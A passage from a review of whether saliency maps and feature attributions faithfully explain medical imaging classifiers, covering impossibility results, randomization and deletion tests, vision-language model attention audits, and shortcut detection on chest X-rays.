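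SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two assumptions, and reasonably large neural networks satisfy the last. Under these assumptions, every rule for interpreting the attribution obeys

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Here sensitivity is the probability that the user recognizes a falling output, and specificity is the probability of recognizing a rising one. Each is calculated for the least favourable model that fits the description. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on each, for a total of 1, and the theorem rules out any higher total.

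In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the patient's value and any chosen attribution. They keep that behaviour fixed and change the rest of the function until the baseline output produces the attribution they want. A model that rises near the patient's value and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution, whatever its value.

### How much the theorem covers

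Because the theorem concerns the worst case, SHAP could still give useful answers for most models that people train. To address this possibility, Bilodeau and colleagues first analyze a simple family of models, $ax^n - x$, in which $a$ is random. Under the conditions they set, the attribution has the opposite sign to the true slope for 25 to 50 percent of the models.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They tested whether attributions could predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

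None of the datasets consisted of medical images, and the image tests examined single pixels, whereas doctors look at whole regions. The experiments therefore show that the problem arises in ordinary trained networks, but not how often a chest X-ray heatmap would mislead a radiologist. The theorem also covers groups of features, so using larger regions does not avoid the problem.

Medical researchers have drawn the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The theorem does not fit this case exactly, because the proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values and a criterion has only two, applied or not applied. The inference is still risky, since positive and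 negative effects can cancel out in a Shapley average.

Several things fall outside the theorem:

- **Linear models.** Their attributions do reveal how the output responds to a change.
- **Very small changes.** The gradient answers questions about these correctly, but it may fail for larger changes.
- **Methods that are not complete and linear.** Standard Grad-CAM is one example, because its ReLU step discards negative evidence and the map no longer adds up to the score. Being outside the theorem does not make a method reliable.
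- **The comparison with the baseline.** An attribution of 1 correctly states how much higher the output is for the patient than for the baseline in the example with one feature. The error lies in using it to predict what happens next.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that attributions to individual features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features. The latter does not contradict the result of Bilodeau and colleagues about groups, because the two theorems rest on different assumptions.

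Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to test it. In their example, a developer wants to know whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output. If the output can never change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs detect a meaningful effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. By their formula, five runs would be enough for a single feature in the same setting. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could test every pixel of a chest film together this way. But it is easy to cover a whole marker and run the model again to test whether the marker affects the output.

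### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine has long used treatments that nobody can fully explain. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium, for example, although researchers do not know exactly why it works. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, uses such treatments to challenge the view that doctors need more than accuracy from software. Babic and colleagues make a similar comparison, noting that many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug but trust it because the FDA has approved it and other experts have examined the evidence.

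The comparison shows that a doctor can be justified in using something opaque, but it does not justify the same trust in current medical AI. Lithium has decades of clinical evidence, whereas Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market through a route that usually requires no clinical trial. A lithium tablet also has the same ingredients in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can drop when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. London's argument therefore supports using opaque models only if someone tests them well and keeps testing them.

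Afroogh and colleagues make a broader proposal based on the same idea, using acetaminophen (paracetamol) as their example. In a February 2026 position paper with more than 40 authors, including Ghassemi, they argue that verification should replace post-hoc explanations for end users. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance without making claims about its inner workings. Doctors and patients would rely on the certificate, much as they rely on drug approval.

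Part of their argument is that a faithful explanation of a complex model is too complicated for its users, while an explanation simple enough to understand is no longer faithful. This supposed paradox has the same weakness as Rudin's second step, because a short statement about one output can be both true and easy to understand. But it does apply to anyone who promises a simple account of the whole model.

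Verification also has a problem when a doctor has to decide about one patient. Having experts check the system on past cases is a form of validation, so it tells the doctor only about average performance. Experts could check each new prediction instead, but then they would have to make the diagnosis themselves, and the software would save them little work. The proposal is more convincing as a way to approve systems than as a replacement for everything a doctor might ask about a particular output.

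### Patients who want to object

A model's good test results may not satisfy a patient who thinks the diagnosis is wrong. Ploug and Holm argue that what counts as a good explanation depends on what the person wants to know. A patient might ask how certain the diagnosis is, why it differs from that of a neighbour with the same symptoms, whether the software is biased, or whether its developer has a conflict of interest. A list of important features answers few of these questions, and the explanation method and then the doctor simplify it before it reaches the patient.

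LIME and saliency maps both explain single outputs, so Ploug and Holm overstate when they claim that most current methods describe how a system works in general and do not explain individual results. Their main point does not depend on this claim. A patient who wants to contest a diagnosis needs some reason to think it is wrong and, ideally, a way to have it reconsidered, such as a second opinion. A heatmap rarely provides either. A patient whose record contains an error is in a better position to contest the diagnosis, but only after learning that the software used the incorrect information.

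The case for validation is limited for the same reason. A high accuracy figure is useful information about the software, but a patient can't use it to argue that their diagnosis is one of the errors.

### In defence of partial explanations

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply to Rudin, Babic and Ghassemi. They accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but point out that human experts cannot describe exactly how they reach their judgements either, and doctors still rely on explanations from colleagues. This is a fair objection to requiring perfect explanations. However, a colleague can answer follow-up questions and reconsider, which a heatmap cannot do.

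Hatherley and colleagues also argue that an approximate explanation can provide functional understanding, the ability to predict how outputs will change when inputs do. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this ability. The impossibility theorem is about the same ability. Explanations may improve people's predictions on average, as in that experiment, but users of SHAP or integrated gradients have no guarantee that explanations will improve their predictions for the particular model they are using.

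Their third argument is that explanations can help doctors justify decisions, though they acknowledge that a good justification may not be the real reason for a decision. Their example is a manager who cites a lack of money when rejecting a proposal but is really worried about losing influence. The lack of money is still a good reason to reject it, but finding the money would not change the manager's mind. Similarly, a heatmap might draw a radiologist's attention to real pneumonia, which justifies treatment even if the network responded to a marker. In that case, it would be a mistake to expect the network's score to fall once the pneumonia clears.

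### Which explanations the arguments rule out

None of these arguments rules out every post-hoc explanation. Rudin's has the broadest aim, but it succeeds only against imitations that claim to match the whole model. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument about location is narrower but, within its scope, harder to answer, because it applies even to a faithful heatmap. The table also shows how the arguments change when the reader is a developer with many cases and access to the model.

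| Argument | What it counts against | When a developer uses the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect match would be the model (Rudin) | Simple models that imitate an opaque one | Weaker, because the developer can measure how often the imitation fails |
| Ersatz understanding (Babic and colleagues) | Any explanation that nobody has tested for faithfulness | Weaker, because the developer can treat it as a hypothesis |
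| Where, but not why (Ghassemi and colleagues) | Heatmaps, especially for a single patient | Weaker, because further tests can identify the feature |
| Impossibility theorem (Bilodeau and colleagues) | Complete and linear attributions that people use to predict the effect of a change | Equally strong, but the developer can run the model instead |
| Grounds to object (Ploug and Holm) | Explanations for patients that cover only the model | Mostly irrelevant |

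Several critics accept this difference. Babic and colleagues see a use for post-hoc explanations in generating hypotheses that researchers can test, and Afroogh and colleagues grant that they help with debugging. If a heatmap highlights a marker in the corner of a film, a developer can cover the marker on a thousand films and measure how the scores change. A radiologist who sees the same heatmap during a busy shift usually has only one film and its score, and cannot run that experiment.

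## Tests of whether saliency maps follow the model

Researchers can test a saliency method even though nobody knows the correct explanation for an image. They can change the model and see whether the map changes, or remove the parts of the image that the map marks and see whether the model's score changes. Some medical studies instead compare maps with a radiologist's markings, which tests how well the maps locate the abnormality rather than whether they reflect how the model decides.

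### Randomizing the model's weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when random numbers replace the weights cannot show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the last layer of a trained network, then the layer before it, and so on down to the first, making new maps at each stage. Their networks classified everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. One of their measures of change was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

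When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights, maps from input gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed this test. The researchers found that the failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model. On a chest X-ray, a method like this might trace the ribs and the outline of the heart regardless of what the network had learned.

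Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The bird in its map of a bird photograph was still recognizable after several stages of randomization. But the signs of the attributions no longer matched those in the original map, and the rank correlation fell to zero when Adebayo and colleagues took the signs into account. Grad-CAM's success also depended on the measure. On an index that compares the visual structure of two pictures, its maps of the photographs stayed about as similar to its original maps as guided backpropagation's maps did to theirs.

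In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize more than 95 percent of them. If a map of a CT scan looked the same whether the network had learned correct diagnoses or randomly assigned ones, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in this test too, but guided backpropagation still assigned positive attribution to most of a handwritten digit.

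Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, repeated the weight test with eight methods on chest X-rays. A method passed if its maps from the trained network and the fully randomized network were less alike than its maps of two different patients. Five methods failed for pneumothorax. Two of the five, integrated gradients and XRAI, were also the only methods to fail for pneumonia. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions. Input gradients failed only for pneumothorax, and Grad-CAM passed for both diseases.

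Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that clearly failed in 2018, passed for both diseases. The studies used different images, and Adebayo and colleagues used no fixed threshold for passing. A result from this test may therefore not hold for another model or dataset, even with the same saliency method.

### Objections to the weight test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected in *A Note about* to an early version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). The early version had dropped the signs of the attributions and included black pixels, which integrated gradients always scores as zero when the baseline is black. Nearly 80 percent of a typical digit image is black, so the shared zeros pushed the correlation close to 1. The correlation fell to about 0.4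 when Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, and to zero when they kept the signs.

The remaining 0.4 arises because integrated gradients multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so bright pixels tend to get large attributions even if the gradients are random. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the structure of the image into the map regardless of the weights. The objection is therefore a better defense of the numbers than of the heatmaps. A doctor who sees an unsigned heatmap could recognize the anatomy in it and wrongly conclude that the network had recognized it too.

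In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attributed failures on this test, which compares maps from a trained network and a random one, to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so both networks may respond to it, and similar maps could be correct for both. They made harder images by placing two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group. Guided backpropagation then marked the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

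A method can also pass because it is noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of unrelated random noise get close to the best possible score on the similarity index, although they explain nothing. A faithful method may score poorly. If a network's early layers do not respond to a plain background, its later layers cannot either, so a faithful map leaves the background dark both before and after the later layers are randomized. In an occlusion test by Binder and colleagues, guided backpropagation did much better than input gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the weight-randomization test.

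*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats randomization tests as necessary but not sufficient. Even calling them necessary requires some care, because the similarity measure or the images can cause a failure. The test is still a useful control. The three-site study *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) included a version that re-initializes only the last parts of the network.

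### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes parts of an image in the map's order of importance and records the model's score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Researchers summarize each test by the area under its score curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

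A hypothetical classifier starts every film at a 10 percent probability of pneumonia. It adds 60 percentage points if the film has a certain hospital's marker in the corner and 20 if there is haze in the lung, and it ignores the heart and ribs. A film with both gets 90 percent. Map A ranks the marker first, then the haze, heart and ribs. Map B ranks the haze first, then the heart, ribs and marker. The table shows the probability, in percent, after each step.

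| Test | Start | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 90 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Deletion, map B | 90 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0.65 |
| Insertion, map A | 10 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Insertion, map B | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 0.35 |

Map A scores better than map B on both tests, although a doctor would probably prefer map B. A test of faithfulness should favor map A because the classifier depends mostly on the marker.

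As with occlusion, real networks may respond to the hole itself, which is unlike anything in their training data. On a chest film, a black square might look like air and raise the score for pneumothorax. Testers can fill the hole with a blurred copy of the image or with values from neighbouring pixels, but each method makes the image unnatural in a different way.

### Pitfalls in a breast MRI study

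*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) showed how much the filling matters by testing seven saliency methods on one breast MRI classifier. The classifier sorts scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them.

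Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in four ways: making them black, making them white, giving them the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking, which stops the network from using a patch, so nothing has to replace it. The table gives deletion scores for a random order and three of the methods; lower scores are better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
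|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM's ranking was hardly better than a random order, and that of HiResCAM, a variant meant to be more faithful, was slightly worse. The patches were far darker than anything in the scans, so they probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the same Grad-CAM maps were far better than random. A researcher who had tried only black patches could have concluded that none of the methods worked.

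These scores need to be compared with those of a random order. Grad-CAM scores 0.347 with black patches and 0.336 with attention masking, but only the first is close to chance.

Which method did best also depended on details of the test. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with attention from all layers, tied with Grad-CAM on deletion with attention masking. It did slightly better when Poolpol and colleagues counted only the first 30 percent of the steps, while Grad-CAM did slightly better on insertion.

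A test that follows the score of one class also favors maps made specifically for that class. Grad-CAM can make separate maps for "benign" and "malignant", but a plain attention map is the same for every class. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps across the classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random baseline of 0.512, while attention from the last layer scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from information about the class.

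The study covers one classifier, which classified only 57 percent of 116 test scans correctly. Maps can be faithful to an inaccurate model, but the ranking may differ for better models. Attention masking works only for transformers, so testers of convolutional networks still have to choose what to put in place of the pixels they remove.

### Comparisons with radiologists' markings

Arun and colleagues also measured how well their eight methods located disease. They scored each map from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the map ranked pixels inside a radiologist's marking above those outside. For comparison, they trained separate networks on the markings to find the disease, and averaged the markings from earlier films into one mask that they used for every patient.

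| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI located disease better than the other saliency methods and was the only one to significantly beat the average mask for either disease. But it had failed the weight test for both, because its maps changed too little when the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones. For pneumonia, two methods that smooth out noise in gradients did better on a random network than on the trained one. Arun and colleagues recommend locating disease with networks trained for that purpose.

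They also compared maps from two separately trained networks of the same design. For pneumothorax, six of the eight methods produced maps whose similarity between the two networks was below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such differences could confuse doctors when a hospital updates its software. They do not prove that the maps are unfaithful, because two networks can reach similar accuracy using different evidence.

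*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) was a larger comparison that tested seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew their own as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average its overlap with the reference was 26.6 percent worse than the human group's, and its hottest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4 percent less often.

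These averages combine very different results for individual findings. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76 percent worse than the human group's for lung lesions, which are often small, but 56 percent better for consolidation. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, which is consistent with the coarse grid behind its maps. The model detected support devices very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the hottest point on the map fell on the device in only 36 percent of cases.

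Either the model or the map could be at fault, as with the pituitary tumours on MRI. Saporta and colleagues describe a "nightmare scenario" in which a developer rejects a sound model because of a bad map.

Good localization is also ambiguous evidence that a saliency map follows the model, because some findings are almost always in the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, turned heatmaps into boxes and moved each box without changing its size. A box in a fixed position was correct, by a lenient criterion, for every film with an enlarged heart. In one dataset, boxes from class activation mapping and Grad-CAM beat the moved boxes on only two to four of seven findings, depending on the setup. Three radiologists did so on four to seven, which shows that the test can be passed.

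### Better localization without better faithfulness

In their brain tumour study, Akter and colleagues add a training objective that rewards the network when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan matches the original scan's map after the same flip or crop. This objective does not use the radiologists' tumour outlines.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
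| Hottest point inside the tumour | 27% | 36% | Better |
| Share of the heat inside the tumour | 11% | 18% | Better |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Better |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Worse |
| Removal of whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | None |

A researcher could report only insertion and claim that the maps had become more faithful, or report only deletion and claim the opposite. Both changes were also small compared with the variation between groups of patients, and Akter and colleagues trained with only one random seed.

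The results for individual tumour types suggest that the damaged images influenced the scores. With ordinary training, meningiomas had high scores for both insertion (0.96) and deletion (0.69), while pituitary tumours had low scores for both (0.43 and 0.07). A network that tends to classify badly damaged scans as meningioma would produce this pattern almost regardless of the maps. The extra training also produced a different network, which may classify damaged scans differently, so even a clear change in these scores would not necessarily mean that the maps had improved.

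Qiu found a similar gap between agreement with radiologists and faithfulness to the model on chest X-rays. A new method called PACE combines a class activation map with a second map of how unusual each patch of the X-ray looks compared with other patients' X-rays. The second map comes from a network that never learned any diagnoses. PACE overlapped better with radiologists' boxes than the two standard methods did, but it was the least faithful of the three in an occlusion test. Diseased tissue often looks unusual, so a map of unusual tissue can find disease whether or not the classifier used that tissue.

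### Vision-language models that read X-rays

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so a doctor can ask it whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart. Developers often illustrate the answer with a heatmap of the model's attention. Sadanandan and Behzadan audited such heatmaps in *Attention Without Grounding* (July 2026). They examined three versions of Google's medical model MedGemma, two of which had extra training, as well as the radiology model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL. All five have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

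The audit consisted of three tests:

1. **Overlap with boxes.** On 637 films, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the areas of highest attention with a radiologist's box around the finding, and with boxes they had moved or placed at random.
2. **Heat inside outlines.** On 643 films with precise outlines, they measured how much of a heatmap's total fell inside the outline and whether its hottest point did.
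3. **Occlusion.** They divided the film into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, covered each patch in turn with uniform grey, and recorded how far this shifted the model towards or away from its answer. This takes 256 runs per film. They then calculated the rank correlation between the resulting map of causal importance and the attention map.

The original MedGemma failed the box test. The radiologist's box had an attention score of 0.037, lower than the scores for the moved box (0.042) and the two kinds of random box (0.048 and 0.052). In the second test, no method applied to any of the vision-language models placed more than 22 percent of its heat inside the outlines.

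In the occlusion test, the correlation between a patch's attention and its causal importance was negative for four of the five models: −0.098 for the original MedGemma, −0.050 and −0.168 for the versions with extra training, and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL, which used a coarser grid. Patches with the most attention tended to matter slightly less than the others, but the correlations were close to zero, so the heatmaps were mostly unrelated to causal importance. On a second set of films, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. Other heatmap methods did not solve the problem. Integrated gradients, for example, had correlations between −0.21 and −0.28 with the size of each patch's effect.

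About 15 percent of the original MedGemma's causal importance fell inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 9 percent of its attention. A doctor who judged the model by its attention heatmaps would probably have underestimated how much it relied on those areas, much as in the nightmare scenario of Saporta and colleagues.

LLaVA-RAD had the only positive correlation on the first set of films, 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1 percent of the time, so covering a patch can hardly affect it. Rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, so shifts of 0.002 and 0.001 count as much as shifts of 2 and 1. LLaVA-RAD's attention agreed slightly with the order of some tiny effects, but an accurate explanation of most of its answers would be that the film made no difference.

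To check that their localization tests could detect a good map, Sadanandan and Behzadan also applied Grad-CAM to two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet. Both passed, but passing only required maps that matched the outlines clearly better than shuffled maps did. The DenseNet's maps had only 21 percent of their heat inside the outlines, about the same as the best vision-language result. Their hottest point was inside in 37.5 percent of cases, compared with 44 to 51 percent for one of the methods on MedGemma. Sadanandan and Behzadan report no occlusion correlation for the two classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show that the classifiers' maps follow causal importance better than the vision-language models' maps do.

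A vision-language model can depend on the right part of an X-ray even if it doesn't provide a usable attention map. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested one such model, CheXagent, which is specialized for chest X-rays, by covering either the area a radiologist had boxed or a random area of the same size. Covering the boxed area affected the model much more than covering the random area on one dataset, but not clearly more on the other.

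### Maps that have earned some trust

The best results so far are for convolutional networks that classify mammograms. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) tested Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion with three types of network on 1,345 views of breasts with cancer. Jaheen removed pixels in order of their importance on the map, starting with either the most or the least important, and replaced them with values estimated from their neighbours. In 94 to 99 percent of views, the network's score fell more when the most important pixels were removed first. With an uninformative map, the order would make no difference on average. These maps therefore clearly contained information about their models, although a map can pass this test and still miss much of what the classifier used.

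Jaheen also found a way to tell whether a map misses a cancer because the map is wrong or because the classifier relies little on the cancer. The method fills in the cancer with surrounding tissue and compares the drop in the classifier's score with the drop from filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere. This measures the classifier's reliance on the cancer without using a saliency map. Grad-CAM's hottest point landed on 44 percent of cancers in dense breasts and 58 percent in other breasts. The classifiers also relied less on the cancers in dense breasts, so some of the poor localization probably came from the classifiers rather than the maps. Differences in lesion type between the two groups explained about half of the gap.

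The evidence for Grad-CAM on chest X-rays is weaker. It passed the weight test of Arun and colleagues, but only narrowly beat a random order in an insertion test on Sadanandan and Behzadan's DenseNet (0.690 to 0.666). In a similar test in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than both a random mask (0.683) and a variant of integrated gradients (0.735). The study advises caution with this test, partly because Grad-CAM's heatmaps looked more focused. But looking focused only makes a heatmap more plausible, and cannot overrule a test of faithfulness. A developer who wants to show Grad-CAM maps to radiologists should therefore test them on the model in question.

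Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout did well on the breast MRI transformer with every method of removing parts of the image except black patches, which gives some reason to trust them there. Integrated gradients did well on mammograms, but doctors can't rely on it to predict how a small change would affect the output, because the impossibility theorem still applies. Guided backpropagation and XRAI have had conflicting or poor results, so neither is a safe default.

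Attention maps from vision-language models have not been shown to reliably identify which area of an image affected an answer. Occlusion is a better choice for this, although its results depend on the patch size and on what fills the covered area, and it can miss evidence that appears in more than one place.

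## Whether saliency maps reveal errors and shortcuts

A saliency map can accurately reflect its model and still have little practical use. Developers hope maps will expose flaws such as shortcuts before a model is released, while hospitals hope an odd-looking map will warn a doctor that a particular output is wrong. If maps help developers, that is no evidence that they will help doctors, because a doctor usually has only one map and cannot run the model again.

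### Hospital markers on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on films from two hospitals, Mount Sinai in New York and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2 percent of the NIH films. On new films from the same two hospitals, the model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.931. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random film with the disease higher than a random film without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On films from a hospital network in Indiana, the AUC fell to 0.815. A rule that ignored the image and scored each film by its hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on films from the two training hospitals.

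The network could have gained much of its apparent skill by recognizing which hospital a film came from. To test this, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets in which 5 percent of patients overall had pneumonia, but the rates at Mount Sinai and NIH varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5 percent, the AUC was 0.739 on films from those two hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9 percent and NIH 0.1 percent, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' films and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's.

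Zech and colleagues applied saliency maps to a separate network they had trained to identify the hospital, not to the pneumonia classifier. This network was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films, and its class activation maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the film to mark the patient's left or right side. The maps therefore showed how a network can recognize a hospital, but not what the pneumonia classifier had used.

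The heatmaps also made the problem look smaller than it was, because Zech and colleagues had scaled them to show only the most influential regions. In the underlying 7 by 7 grid, an average of about 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify an image as coming from NIH with at least 95 percent certainty. A developer who saw only the finished heatmap might crop out the token and think the problem was solved.

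Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which department a film came from, and it distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. They found out why by looking at the films themselves. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency films had inverted colours, with air shown in white.

In 2020 several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They had taken the positive films from one source and the negative films from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on films from new hospitals. Networks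 trained on films from a single Spanish region also did much worse elsewhere.

DeGrave and colleagues then drew saliency maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the letters that show left and right, the edges of the film, or the diaphragm. To find out whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative film. In the pair they report, the swap raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative film about a millionfold and lowered them for the positive film by a factor of about 280. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative film's odds more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive film's odds more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the film,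 where they tended to be in the positive films, multiplied the odds by about 700.

The loss of performance at new hospitals had already suggested that something was wrong. The maps then suggested what to swap, and the swaps showed that the letters affected the output. Without such an experiment, researchers can only guess whether a marked feature is a shortcut. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM mostly marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, while finer gradient maps also marked heart monitor wires, tubes and annotations. The researchers could say only that these marks "possibly" reflected shortcuts.

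DeGrave and colleagues warn that tests at new hospitals can miss shortcuts too. Their networks could recognize a patient's sex on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data, so a classifier that used sex as a clue to COVID-19 might do well there for the wrong reason. This is a reason to look inside a model as well as test it, but Janizek says in an account from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

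### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect the source of the films before they made any saliency maps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would help someone with no such suspicion. They planted shortcuts in training data. For a network that estimates bone age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital's tag to every film of a child who had not reached puberty. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as dependent on the shortcut if adding it to clean images moved more than 85 percent of them into the shortcut's class. For the normal networks, the figure had to be below 10 percent.

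The researchers used an index of visual similarity to compare pairs of maps. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the "ideal map" marks only the tag.

| Maps compared | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent network on a film with the tag, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
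| Normal network on a film with the tag, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dependent and normal networks on films without the tag | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When a film had the tag, saliency maps marked it both for the dependent network and for the normal network, which ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the tag. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarks and image lightness, likewise concludes that explanations are driven by how much a feature stands out rather than by how informative it is for the task.

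The last row represents a developer who has only films without the tag. If the two networks' maps look alike, as they did with guided backpropagation, the developer can't detect the shortcut by comparing them. The maps differed considerably with the other two methods, so the numbers support the paper's pessimistic conclusion less clearly than its text suggests. But a developer rarely has a normal network for comparison, and maps can also differ for harmless reasons, as Arun and colleagues found with separately trained networks of the same design. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts, but it also relies on comparing models with and without the shortcut.

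The blurred background defeated every attribution method, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who saw no explanations gave a classifier with a planted shortcut a median rating of 4. Those who saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had mentioned possible shortcuts. Participants with these maps gave a sound classifier a median of 4, so they rated the flawed one lower but did not reject it. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, knew about possible shortcuts and saw a concept-based explanation. This explanation measured how strongly named concepts affected the output, so someone had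 to think of the right concept first.

Based on this work, a developer who wants to confirm that a model uses a visible shortcut should compute saliency maps on images that contain the shortcut, for the class it favours. A map for another class, or of an image without the shortcut, may show nothing unusual.

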